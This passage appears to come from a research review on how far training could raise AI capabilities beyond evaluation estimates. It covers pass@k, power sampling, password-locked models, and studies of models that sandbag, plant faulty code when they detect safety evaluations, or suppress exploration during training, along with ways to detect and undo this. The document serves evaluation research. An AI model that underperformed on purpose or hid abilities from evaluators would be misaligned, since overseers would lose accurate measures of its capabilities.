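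Repeated sampling can miss rare answers. With 256 samples, an evaluator has only a 23% chance of seeing an answer that the model gives 0.1% of the time. But sharpening could in principle make that answer nearly certain if the model scores it above every alternative.

### Starting models that overtake trained ones

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence for the hopeful argument. It compares starting models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on correct maths answers or on software tests. If these rewards don't help models solve more problems at large k (many samples per problem), label-free rewards probably won't either, because they carry less information about which answers are correct.

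The trained models, built on Llama-3.1-8B and on Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, scored higher than the starting models when each had one attempt. As the number of attempts, k, grew into the tens or hundreds, the starting models overtook them on every maths benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32B starting model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The pattern was the same in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass a test suite.

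Yue and colleagues also asked whether the trained model's solutions were new. On the AIME 2024 competition, the starting model could also solve nearly all the problems the trained model solved. The starting model gave the trained model's responses probabilities similar to those of its own likelier outputs, although this check covered only two problems. Training on a stronger model's responses, by contrast, raised the whole pass@k curve, so comparing these curves can detect when training widens a model's range of abilities.

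In these experiments, pass@256 was a safe but very loose upper bound on single-attempt accuracy. Across six reinforcement learning algorithms, every trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the starting model's pass@256. An evaluator who treated pass@256 as the ceiling would therefore overestimate the accuracy that many models could reach through ordinary training.

### Sharpening without training

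An evaluator can get a tighter estimate by sampling from the sharpened distribution directly. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, do this for the power distribution with exponent α = 4. They build up the response in blocks of 192 tokens:

1. Write the next block at a low temperature.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the response so far and rewrite everything after it.
3. Keep the new version y′ in place of the old version y with probability min{1, (p(y′)/p(y))^α · q(y | y′)/q(y′ | y)}, where p is the model's probability for the text and q is the chance that step 2 turns one version into the other.
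4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then go on to the next block.

If the old and new versions are equally easy to propose, the program always keeps the new one when it is more probable, and keeps it one time in sixteen when it is half as probable. It uses no answer key, verifier or training.

The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The last column shows results for the same model after GRPO training on maths problems with correct answers. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems.

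| Benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |

Power sampling came within 4 points of GRPO on maths and science and beat it on programming, which the GRPO training had not covered. Most of the improvement over ordinary sampling came from lowering the temperature, which accounted for 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained on MATH-500. At large k, power sampling's pass@k converged with the starting model's, while GRPO's levelled off below it.

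Power sampling also predicted the result of label-free training well in Tomihari and Sato's experiments. The model's score with power sampling before self-training was within a point of the best score they reported after self-training.

A simpler test is to draw N samples and keep the one with the highest probability. Huang and colleagues tried this with up to 50 samples on tasks including school maths, competition maths and university science. The gains usually levelled off after 10 or 20 samples, so an evaluator can run this test with little compute.

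Power sampling used 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH-500, where answers averaged 679 tokens. This multiple grows in proportion to answer length, so with the same block size, a 6,500-token answer would take about 85 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a different algorithm for sampling from the same distribution that runs 7 to 40 times faster with comparable accuracy.

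More seriously, power sampling can miss what training would add on hard problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested it on Qwen3-4B-Base, a raw pretrained model. It scored 9.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling and 23.1% after reinforcement learning with correct answers. On AIME 2025, it beat ordinary sampling by about 4 points but only matched greedy decoding. Power sampling also made the model fail more often in long answers, with the share of responses that never reached a final answer rising from 12.2% to 22.4%.

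In the three models Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested, power sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning, even on MATH-500. Their results differ from Karan and Du's partly because they measured gains from a starting model already sampling at a temperature of 0.6. Karan and Du's method recovered about 61% of GRPO's gain on MATH-500 when measured from the low-temperature score. That is still more than twice the share Zhang, Lu and colleagues found, so the choice of models and training data probably matters as well.

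After training, the model began its responses with "Alright". Forcing the untrained model to start with that word raised its pass@1 on the AIME problems from 10.0% to 13.2%. This was a larger gain than power sampling gave, and about a third of the gain from training. Evaluators would be unlikely to think of trying this word without first seeing the trained model.

### Training past the majority vote

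The majority vote is an even weaker bound, since TTRL exceeded it by 12 and 17 points on two models. He et al. show that more votes would not have closed this gap. The larger model's majority-vote accuracy rose only from 49.2% with 32 votes to 50.8% with 1,024, and the smaller model's fell slightly.

He et al. conclude that the trained models can solve a broader range of problems than the starting models, but the comparison with majority voting doesn't establish that. If a starting model gives the right answer 20% of the time and a particular wrong answer 30% of the time, the wrong answer will tend to win the majority vote, but the model will almost certainly solve the problem at least once in 50 attempts. Training that makes the right answer more common than the wrong one would beat the majority vote without enabling the model to solve any new problems. To show a broader range, they would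 have had to compare pass@k at large k, which they did not do in this test.

Training on correct answers can also outperform voting. On the 120 AIME problems used by Zhang, Lu and colleagues, a vote over 16 samples from the starting model was right 16.7% of the time, while the trained model was right in 19.3% of single attempts. The starting model's pass@16 was higher than both, at 30%.

### Training past pass@k

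Several groups report that reinforcement learning can also exceed the starting model's pass@k, though they disagree about when this happens. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training can narrow the range of problems a model can solve and that prolonged training widens it. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained a trillion-parameter model, found the opposite order, with pass@1024 rising early and then levelling off while pass@1 kept climbing.

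The model's state before reinforcement learning may explain much of the conflict. In a controlled experiment, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had covered the task thinly and the training problems were at the edge of the model's competence. Pretraining usually covers maths and programming well, which fits the results of Yue and colleagues. It may not cover dangerous subjects well if developers have filtered them out of the data, so pass@k could be a worse guide to the ceiling there. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that pass@32 rose when reinforcement learning started directly from a pretraining checkpoint, before any fine-tuning on worked solutions.

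The clearest case of training expanding a model's abilities comes from *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025). Before training, a model that reads images solved none of the harder mazes, even with 512 attempts. After training, it solved about 10% of the mazes with two turns.

Such a jump is possible even if training only moves probability between tokens. In its developers' toy model, simple self-distillation raised the chance of the right token at each lock from 75% to 94.8%. For a program with 40 such locks, the success rate would rise from about 1 in 100,000 to about 12%, yet 512 samples from the starting model would almost certainly all have failed. A finite pass@k is therefore not a strict bound on what even label-free training can achieve. An evaluator could get some of the same improvement by lowering the temperature, but this would reduce exploration at the forks.

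Choosing problems by difficulty also seems to help. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that five starting models together left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts each. After each model trained on a curriculum fitted to what it could already do, 226 of these became solvable. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved results at 256 attempts only a little and sometimes made them worse.

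The figure of 226 probably overstates the effect of training, because the untrained model would have solved some of those problems with another 256 attempts. In the AIME results of Zhang, Lu and colleagues, the starting model solved 52.5% of problems within 128 attempts and 61.6% within 256, so the second 128 attempts solved about a fifth of the problems that the first 128 had missed, without any training. The total number of unsolved problems is a fairer measure for the curriculum experiment. It fell from 538 to 350, which means that 38 problems were solved before training but not after.

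*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning also makes some unsolved problems solvable, but that a larger number become unsolvable as training continues, so the gains don't show up in total pass@256. An evaluator should therefore look at each dangerous task separately.

Agents that work over many steps may gain more from training. In *KARL* (2026), a trained agent's best score from two attempts exceeded the best from sixteen by its starting model, GLM 4.5 Air. But sixteen attempts are too few to show what the starting model could reach. On factual questions, by contrast, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that trained models had a clear advantage up to 64 attempts, which shrank towards 256. This suggests that training mostly made it easier to recall facts the starting model already contained. Many samples may therefore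 expose hazardous knowledge that a model rarely recalls.

These expansion results depend on rewards from outside the model, which can reinforce a rare success that label-free rewards would usually make less likely. The results therefore give much more reason to doubt pass@k as a bound on verifier-based training than on label-free training.

### Why five attempts are too few

The most striking rise in pass@k after label-free training comes from simple self-distillation. After this training, Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved slightly more problems with one attempt than it had with five before, and its pass@5 rose by 18 points. Zhang and colleagues at Apple found that changing the temperature did not explain the rise. On hard problems, the retrained model's pass@5 was still 19.4 points above the starting model's best.

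A ceiling based on five attempts would therefore have been wrong. But the rise doesn't show that the model can solve problems that were previously out of reach, because pass@5 also rises when the model succeeds more often on problems it could already solve. For example, if training raises the success rate on a problem from 5% to 20%, pass@5 rises from 23% to 67%, while pass@256 was already above 99.9% and hardly changes.

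To tell these apart, the researchers would need to draw several hundred or a thousand samples per problem from both models, each at its best temperature, and check whether the two curves meet. They would also need to draw new samples from the starting model on every problem that only the retrained model solved, to remove the effect of luck. Apple's study reports only k = 1 and k = 5, so it doesn't show whether simple self-distillation moved the large-k limit.

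### What limits pass@k in practice

When an attacker can't tell which sample is correct, as with laboratory protocols, pass@k shows whether the model can produce a correct answer rather than what the attacker can use.

Guessing inflates scores from repeated sampling. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns that large numbers of samples eventually produce accidental correct answers on tasks with few possible answers. On a question with four options, 16 random guesses include the correct answer 99% of the time. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses per problem would solve about 23% of the problems, and 1,024 would solve about 64%. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, most models answered most questions correctly at least once in 50 samples, but several of the tasks were multiple-choice or true-or-false, where that result is almost no evidence of ability.

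Reading a model's reasoning can separate lucky guesses from real solutions. Yue and colleagues checked the school maths problems that the starting model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25. On AIME 2024, they found a valid chain for five of the six problems they could judge. Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though the AIME sample is very small. The check takes an expert's time, which is scarce in dangerous subjects.

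There may be no natural value of k at which to stop. The starting model tested by Zhang, Lu and colleagues still gained 9 points when they doubled the number of attempts from 128 to 256, which brought it level with the trained model (61.6% against 61.4%). A hybrid that took the trained model's preferred token at the 4% of positions where the two models disagreed, and otherwise sampled from the starting model, reached 67.5%. Its lead over the starting model could be due to chance, but the result suggests that neither model's pass@256 measures everything an attacker could get by combining them. Zhang, Lu and colleagues caution that a finite pass@k can't identify every path open to a model.

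Making many attempts per task is expensive when the tasks are long agent tasks. If one attempt at a hacking exercise costs $5, then 256 attempts at each of 100 exercises cost $128,000. Retraining Qwen3-30B-Instruct with simple self-distillation was estimated to cost at most about $2,200, not counting the samples. For long tasks, retraining the model and testing it with a few attempts may be cheaper than estimating the effect of retraining by repeated sampling. Repeated sampling may also be a poor use of the budget, since refining the prompt has worked better in hacking exercises.

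A small number of failures can't rule out a low success rate. If a model fails a task 16 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 17%, at the 95% confidence level. After 256 failures in a row, it could be as high as 1.2%, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 failures in a row.

The importance of a 1-in-1,000 success rate depends on how much a failed attempt sets the attacker back. Someone who can rehearse an intrusion on a private copy of the target, with a program that checks for success, can run a thousand attempts and use the one that works. On a live network, failed attempts would probably raise an alarm before one succeeded. With a pathogen, each attempt could take weeks of laboratory work. Verifier-based training can make rare successes common, so evaluators should record them even when they pose no danger yet.

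### What each measure bounds

None of these measures on the starting model gives a strict upper bound on what training can achieve.

| Measure on the starting model | What it estimates | What can exceed it |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 at the best temperature | The result of a single attempt today | Almost any successful training |
| Majority-vote accuracy | Single-attempt accuracy after training on votes | TTRL, by 12 and 17 points in the tests by He and colleagues |
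| Accuracy with power sampling, or with the most probable of N samples | Single-attempt accuracy after sharpening towards likely responses | Training that improves how the model works through long problems |
| Pass@k with k in the hundreds | What an attacker with a verifier and k attempts can get today, and a loose upper estimate of single-attempt accuracy after label-free training | More attempts, verifier-based training on well-chosen problems, and possibly label-free training on tasks with many steps |

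## Models whose abilities were hidden on purpose

When training fails to raise an ordinary model's score, researchers can't tell whether the method was weak or the model had nothing left to show. They can avoid this problem by hiding an ability that they know a model has. They train the model to do badly at a task unless the prompt contains a password, then try to bring the ability back without using the password. The score with the password shows how much there was to recover:

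share of gap recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score).

If a model scores 20% when locked and 65% with the password, a method that raises the locked score to 56% recovers 80% of the gap.

Such models also stand in for a possible future problem called sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on an evaluation.

### How a password lock works

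Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They fine-tuned a capable model to imitate a strong model's responses when the prompt contained a password, and a much weaker model's responses to similar problems when it didn't. The password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. Most of the training prompts without the password had a different sentence in its place, so the model had to learn the exact password.

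The researchers locked four abilities: programming, competition maths, explaining the bug in a program, and answering the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. For the first three, the strong models were 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek models and the weak one was Pythia-1B. The researchers first trained Pythia to copy the strong model's answers so that it would at least attempt each task.

### What a few demonstrations recover

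A single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability in tasks with long answers, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. One worked solution can't teach a model to program, so the training must have restored an ability the model already had. Recovering performance on MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. The model never quite became as good at explaining programming mistakes as it was with the password.

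Training on poor demonstrations recovered less of the hidden ability, no matter how many there were. Locked models trained on demonstrations from Llama-7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below their scores with the password. An evaluator who fine-tunes a new model on an older model's answers could therefore underestimate the new model.

Good demonstrations also unlocked abilities they didn't cover. Training on one area of maths restored the model's ability in the others, and this largely worked even when each area had its own password.

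### When reinforcement learning fails

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried training without demonstrations, checking success automatically instead. In their simplest version, the model attempted 640 problems once each, a program kept the 64 best attempts, and the researchers trained the model on those. They repeated this for 50 rounds.

The method depends on how often the locked model succeeds by luck. If it solves 10% of the problems, a typical round yields about 64 correct attempts, enough to fill the training set. At 1%, only about six of the 64 training examples are correct, and the rest are failures picked at random. At 0.1%, more than half of the rounds contain no correct attempt. Consistent with this pattern, training recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining mistakes, but did much worse in maths, where imitations of Pythia-1B were hardly ever right.

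Other locks can prevent reinforcement learning from restoring performance on tasks the original model does well. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to write subtly faulty code when a prompt contained a sign of a safety evaluation. Its code passed about 65% of test cases without the sign and about 20% with it. Reinforcement learning restored the performance of a weakly locked version, but a strongly locked one did not improve because it succeeded so rarely that training had too little to reinforce.

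Supervised fine-tuning undid even the strong lock in about 100 steps. It used only high-scoring demonstrations from Qwen3-4B, a smaller model. In the earlier experiments, Llama-7B's unfiltered demonstrations had done much less to restore hidden abilities. The models and tasks differ, but the comparison suggests that a weak model's demonstrations are good enough if the mistakes are filtered out. Filtering requires a verifier, which a label-free attacker doesn't have.

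### Stronger locks

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) tested elicitation methods against a password lock designed to be harder to break. Ordinary password locking trains only the model's output. The stronger version adds circuit breaking, which also trains the model's internal activity to differ when the password is absent. On a coding task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability hidden by the stronger lock. Jang and colleagues summarise the study as finding that fine-tuning methods were generally the most effective overall.

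A later retest complicates that conclusion. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of locked model from *The Elicitation Game*, built on Mistral. Attention heads are the components that carry information between tokens. The table gives the models' accuracy without the password.

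| Method | Password lock, pretrained model | Password lock, instruct model | Circuit-broken, pretrained model | Circuit-broken, instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five correct examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
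| Training a few chosen attention heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

On the ordinary locks, prompting recovered at least about twice as much accuracy as full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning probably did badly because the main comparison used only four demonstrations, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues had needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. Nearly every method failed on the circuit-broken instruct model. An evaluator who tried only prompts, or only fine-tuning on a handful of examples, would have misjudged the maximum capability of at least one of these models.

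Editing a model's internal activity while it runs can also recover hidden abilities. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) recovered 99% of the gap on the password-locked Mistral-7B-Instruct from *The Elicitation Game*, 94% on the pretrained version, and 44% on a locked Gemma-2-9B. The method also brought out hidden coding ability in three models, but those had ordinary password locks, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken coding model.

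### Removing concealment is easier than detecting it

In all these experiments the researchers knew which models were hiding something. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), however, a red team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which ones were underperforming and on which tests.

Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that imitated the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, while Oak did so only on capture-the-flag hacking exercises. The other three had no hidden abilities, but two had distracting habits such as overusing double negatives. The third, Yew, was the 8B model with extra layers that did nothing.

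Without permission to train the models, the blue team classified one of the five correctly. It judged only Cedar fit to deploy and gave a 95% probability that Yew was sandbagging. Cedar was hard to catch because it made the same kinds of mistakes as a genuinely weaker model. Jang and colleagues had more success with an AI monitor that read only their model's finished code and justifications. But their model planted bugs, which are probably easier to recognise than a weak model's ordinary errors.

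Once it could train the models, the blue team fine-tuned them on one demonstration of a task by a stronger model, then kept the version with the best score. This revealed that Cedar was underperforming. The team ran out of time to try the method on Oak's hacking exercises, but tests after the game showed that it would have worked there too. On the tasks where they had been underperforming, the training raised both models' scores above what they got with the password.

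The same training also raised the scores of models whose abilities hadn't been hidden. One gained 10 points on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, and the ordinary 8B model that the blue team had as a reference gained 10 points on part of a reasoning benchmark. A higher score after fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that a model's abilities were hidden. This hardly matters for estimating the most a model can do, since the first score was too low in either case. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train on the evaluation task to remove any sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it.

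The training has to match the task. Training Oak on other tasks did almost nothing for its hacking score, although one science demonstration raised Cedar's score on the hacking exercises by 17 points. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't help and mostly lowered their scores.

Adding random noise to a model is a popular way to detect concealment because it may disrupt the mechanism hiding an ability before it damages the ability itself. In the auditing game, the best noise level raised accuracy by an average of 9% of its starting value on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 4% where they weren't. That difference is too small to identify a sandbagger reliably. Niyigaba and colleagues had better results from switching off selected attention heads. When Mistral-24B was instructed to underperform, this raised its MMLU score from about 24% to 53%. Across the four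 models they tested, scores under honest instructions fell by no more than 1.25 points. The method may therefore produce fewer false alarms than fine-tuning, but the honest scores came from the same models under a different prompt, not from separate models without hidden abilities.

### What label-free training would probably do

In theory, label-free training should recover little of the ability hidden by a well-made password lock. Without the password, the model imitates a weaker model and almost never samples the hidden answers, so sharpening moves it towards the weaker model's most common answers. If that weaker model's majority vote is right on 25% of problems, majority-vote training should take the locked model to roughly 25%, even if it scores 65% with the password.

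No published experiment appears to have tested this directly. The closest is a sanity check in an appendix by Greenblatt and colleagues. They fine-tuned locked models on responses from the weak model that the locked models had been trained to imitate. These responses are close to what the locked models would have written themselves. Accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Surprisingly, a few samples sometimes worked better than many.

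The gains may have occurred because updates from a model's own unaltered samples cancel out only over many samples. Repeating a few samples many times pushes the weights in an arbitrary direction, which may damage a fragile lock. The gains were small compared with those from good demonstrations. They were largest when training ran for four times as many passes, and a toy model locked from the start of its training didn't improve.

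Other evidence suggests that poor training data can break a lock. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* instructed gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to give wrong answers to olympiad maths problems. The researchers then trained it on another model's everyday chat, written in pirate style. Its maths score went up because the training had made it worse at following instructions in general, including the instruction to fail. Pirate chat no longer helped when the sandbagging instruction appeared only in the test, not during training. The researchers also tried to train sandbagging into the model's weights, but had trouble making a version that such weak methods didn't undo.

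This fits the near-gibberish run in the coding experiments, where the training data also can't have taught the skill. But that run added 5.7 points, while the gap in the strongly locked coding model was about 45. Disturbing a lock is also a different effect from improving how a model chooses its tokens, so success at one is weak evidence about the other.

*Sleeping Secrets* (2026) comes closer to a true label-free test, although its models had no password lock. It tested whether fine-tuning could restore access to private facts about people that a model had learned earlier. The attack collected the model's own answers, kept those the model rated most likely, and trained the model on them. In GPT-2, OPT and Qwen3 models, one round improved recovery of the target facts by 6 to 21 percentage points. Recovery was much weaker for arbitrary pairings and after unlearning, which is training meant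 to remove the facts. Label-free training can therefore bring back some information that a model no longer readily gives, but deliberate suppression makes this much harder.

Whether self-training unlocks a password-locked model may depend on how often the lock fails. Suppose a locked model slips into its strong behaviour in 1% of samples. A majority vote would normally reject these samples. Selecting the most probable response might not, because a capable model often assigns a higher probability to each token. If the top strong response averages 97% per token and the top weak one 85%, then over 50 tokens the strong response has a probability of about 0.2%, including the 1% chance of a slip, and the weak one has about 0.03%. A batch of 50 samples has a 40% chance of containing a slip, and training on the selected responses could gradually unlock the model.

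The settings for simple self-distillation matter for the same reason. Suppose the model slips into its stronger behaviour only when it samples a particular early token, which has a probability of 1%, against 99% for the token that leads to weak behaviour. Top-p truncation at 0.8 removes the unlikely token, so training would reinforce the weak behaviour. Sampling at a temperature of 2 without truncation, as in the near-gibberish run, would raise that token's probability to about 9%. The rest of each sample would be poor, but the model would train on the switch to its stronger behaviour.

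These predictions would be easy to check because Taylor and colleagues have released their locked models. A researcher could sample from Cedar without its password, train it with and without truncation, and compare the results with its score when given the password. Cedar would be a demanding test because the red team trained it to match the weaker model's full token probabilities, which should leave few traces of the hidden ability.

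### Locked models and ordinary under-elicitation

Artificial locks probably make training with demonstrations look more powerful than it is on ordinary models. Greenblatt and colleagues had specifically trained the strong behaviour into most of their models before hiding it, so it was readily available once the lock was removed. An ability that nobody has trained for may take many more examples to bring out. How a model was locked also affects how much data it takes to unlock. In a toy task, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much as models locked by fine-tuning.

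Models that hide abilities for their own reasons could be even harder to expose. A password-locked model follows a fixed rule, whereas a model that reasons about its situation might change its behaviour during the training meant to reveal its abilities. Jang and colleagues found that current frontier models can reason explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they have enough information about their training. However, anyone who can read that reasoning might be able to tell what the model is doing.

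For label-free training, the bias is probably in the opposite direction, making the method look less effective than it would be on ordinary models. An ordinary model that underperforms usually gives the right answer in some of its samples, and on many problems the right answer is already the most common one. A good lock removes that advantage. Failure on Cedar therefore wouldn't show that label-free training would fail on an ordinary model with the same hidden ability, but success would give evaluators good reason to distrust capability ceilings estimated by prompting alone.

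The password score is not a true ceiling either, because training can raise a model's score beyond what the right prompt can reach. Oak's score on the hacking exercises rose by 13 points with the password but by about 35 after training on one demonstration. The additional 22 or so points came from ability that nobody had hidden, or from what the demonstration taught. An evaluator who had guessed the password would have removed all the deliberate concealment and still reported a ceiling far too low.

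## Self-training and other adaptation in dangerous domains

In 2025, two groups trained models on tasks close to those in dangerous-capability evaluations. A group led by Princeton University improved a hacking agent for less than $36, and OpenAI tried to make one of its open-weight models as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Neither tried label-free training, but their results show how much training of any kind could add to a model's abilities in these subjects, and the reasons they succeeded or failed suggest where label-free training might work.

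### Training a hacking agent on its own successes

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) came closest to a direct test in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight programming model, in a scaffold that lets it run commands and submit flags. The exercises came from InterCode CTF, a benchmark drawn from a competition for high-school students. After removing ten broken exercises, they used 54 for training and 36 for testing, with a similar mix of difficulty in each group.

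The agent attempted each of the 54 training exercises once and captured 33 flags. The researchers split the 33 successful attempts into 181 pairs of a prompt and the agent's next step, then fine-tuned the model on them. After five passes through the pairs, the model scored higher than the original on the test exercises, whether it had one attempt or several. Ten passes gave a higher single-attempt score on the training exercises but lower scores with many attempts on both the training and test exercises, because the model's attempts had become too similar.

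This was verifier-based training, because the flag told the researchers which attempts to keep. A label-free version would also have trained on the failed attempts, which made up about 40% of the total. No published study appears to have compared the two methods for hacking. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes a programming experiment in which Haluptzok and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on solutions written by a larger one. The small model's score rose from 7.5% to 21.5% when it trained on unchecked solutions, and to 38.2% when a Python interpreter had checked them. The check therefore accounted for more than half of the gain. Checking may matter even more when a model trains on its own solutions, since Lee and Liang found that training on unfiltered ones lowered Qwen3-4B's score.

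The hacking result also rests on a narrow set of exercises. Each test exercise counts for 2.8 percentage points, and the study's confidence intervals cover variation between runs but not the choice of exercises. The training and test exercises came from the same competition, so the agent may have learned habits particular to that competition.

Harder exercises would give the agent fewer successes to learn from. On a university-level benchmark of 200 exercises, the original agent solved only about 3% per attempt. At that rate, one pass through 54 exercises would yield about two successes, and collecting 33 successes would take roughly 1,000 attempts. If each attempt used as much compute as in the original experiment, they would take about 32 GPU-hours, or $140. An attacker could easily afford this, but most of the successes would probably come from the same few easy exercises.

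### Where the 40% gain came from

Wei and colleagues also compared five ways of using 8 hours on an Nvidia H100 GPU: making more attempts, allowing more steps per attempt, refining the prompt after each failure, self-training, and having the model redesign its own scaffold. The original agent solved 58% of the test exercises with one attempt. The best method raised this by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%.

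That method was prompt refinement, in which the model read the record of its own failed attempt and wrote advice for the next one, naming one thing to stop doing and up to three to try. Self-training used 7.1 of the 8 GPU-hours (1.7 for collecting attempts, 4.3 for fine-tuning and 1.1 for testing). The remaining 0.9 GPU-hours allowed at most three further attempts per exercise.

Most of the 40% gain came from allowing more attempts. After ten rounds of prompt refinement, an average of 6.7 of the 36 exercises remained unsolved. Ten attempts without refinement left 7.3 unsolved, a relative gain of about 37% in exercises solved over a single attempt. Reporting pass@10 would therefore have captured nearly all of the improvement, while a single-attempt score would have underestimated the achievable solve rate by more than 20 percentage points.

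Some of the rest probably came from fixing superficial failures. In the first round of the refinement experiment, the agent failed 16.2 exercises on average. In 6.6 of these, it either filled its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) or wrote output in a format the scaffold could not read. After ten rounds, formatting failures had dropped from 2.9 to 0.2.

Self-training has an advantage when the attacker gets only one attempt, for example against a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords. Wei and colleagues note that the attacker can build a copy of such a target, train on the copy and then attack the real one. Even then, the attacker might try a simpler change first. Letting the agent take up to 40 steps instead of 20 raised its single-attempt score and took 2.5 GPU-hours, about a third of what self-training used.

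### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

OpenAI ran a much more ambitious test on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model, before releasing it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical skill, strong training software, data on the dangerous subject and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They acted as that attacker, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods.

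The researchers first removed gpt-oss's refusals by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to answer questions while browsing the web, using public and internal datasets and laboratory protocols in which it had to find errors inserted by o3, another OpenAI model. For hacking, they trained it in a terminal on 264 capture-the-flag exercises and held out professional-level ones for testing. All of this training relied on correct answers, a stronger model or a verifier.

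| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals before training | Nearly total on one test, few on the others | None |
| Help from web browsing | Substantial | Useful in 4% of cases |
| Change after training | Large on some tests | Slight, within the margin of error |
| Compared with o3 | One point better on one internal test, worse on the rest | Equal or worse |

OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level in both biology and hacking. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally better at biology than three leading open-weight models of the time (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking), but the researchers had not fine-tuned those. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was still worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols, even though part of its training targeted that skill. In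 hacking, it completed none of five simulated network attacks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High in either subject.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser. An evaluator could have observed much of this improvement by testing a version of the model that did not refuse and had web access, without any further training in biology.

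In one experiment, taking the most common of several answers scored no better than a single answer on multiple-choice tests of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. Label-free training on majority-vote answers would therefore probably have improved scores little on those questions. TTRL did beat the starting model's majority vote in mathematics, but it had only a small effect on GPQA's science questions, which are more like these tests.

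The small gain in hacking contrasts with the Princeton result, even though OpenAI assumed an attacker with more than 25,000 times the budget. Differences between the starting models probably explain part of the contrast. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, and a few hundred more exercises did not fix its remaining failures, which were general, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and abandoning good approaches too early. Simple self-distillation also tended to help less when the developer had already trained a model to reason at length.

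OpenAI's scoring of the exercises could also have hidden an improvement, because it counted an exercise as solved if any of 12 attempts worked. Doubling the success rate of a single attempt from 20% to 40% would raise the chance of solving that exercise only from 93% to nearly 100%.

Wallace and colleagues tried other ways to improve gpt-oss at hacking, none of which added more than four points. They fine-tuned it on successful attempts by an early version of o3, both in their original form and after gpt-oss had reworded them. They also had the model propose several next steps and choose the best. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional exercise to solve 75% of them.

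The test probably underestimates what the best-equipped attackers could achieve, because the training data contained no previously unknown flaws in real software and the scaffold was basic. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, established evaluation methods cannot produce high-confidence estimates of worst-case risk. Even so, label-free training alone would probably not have exceeded OpenAI's ceiling for gpt-oss, because even rewards based on captured flags had not brought the model up to o3's level in hacking.

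### Open-weight models since gpt-oss

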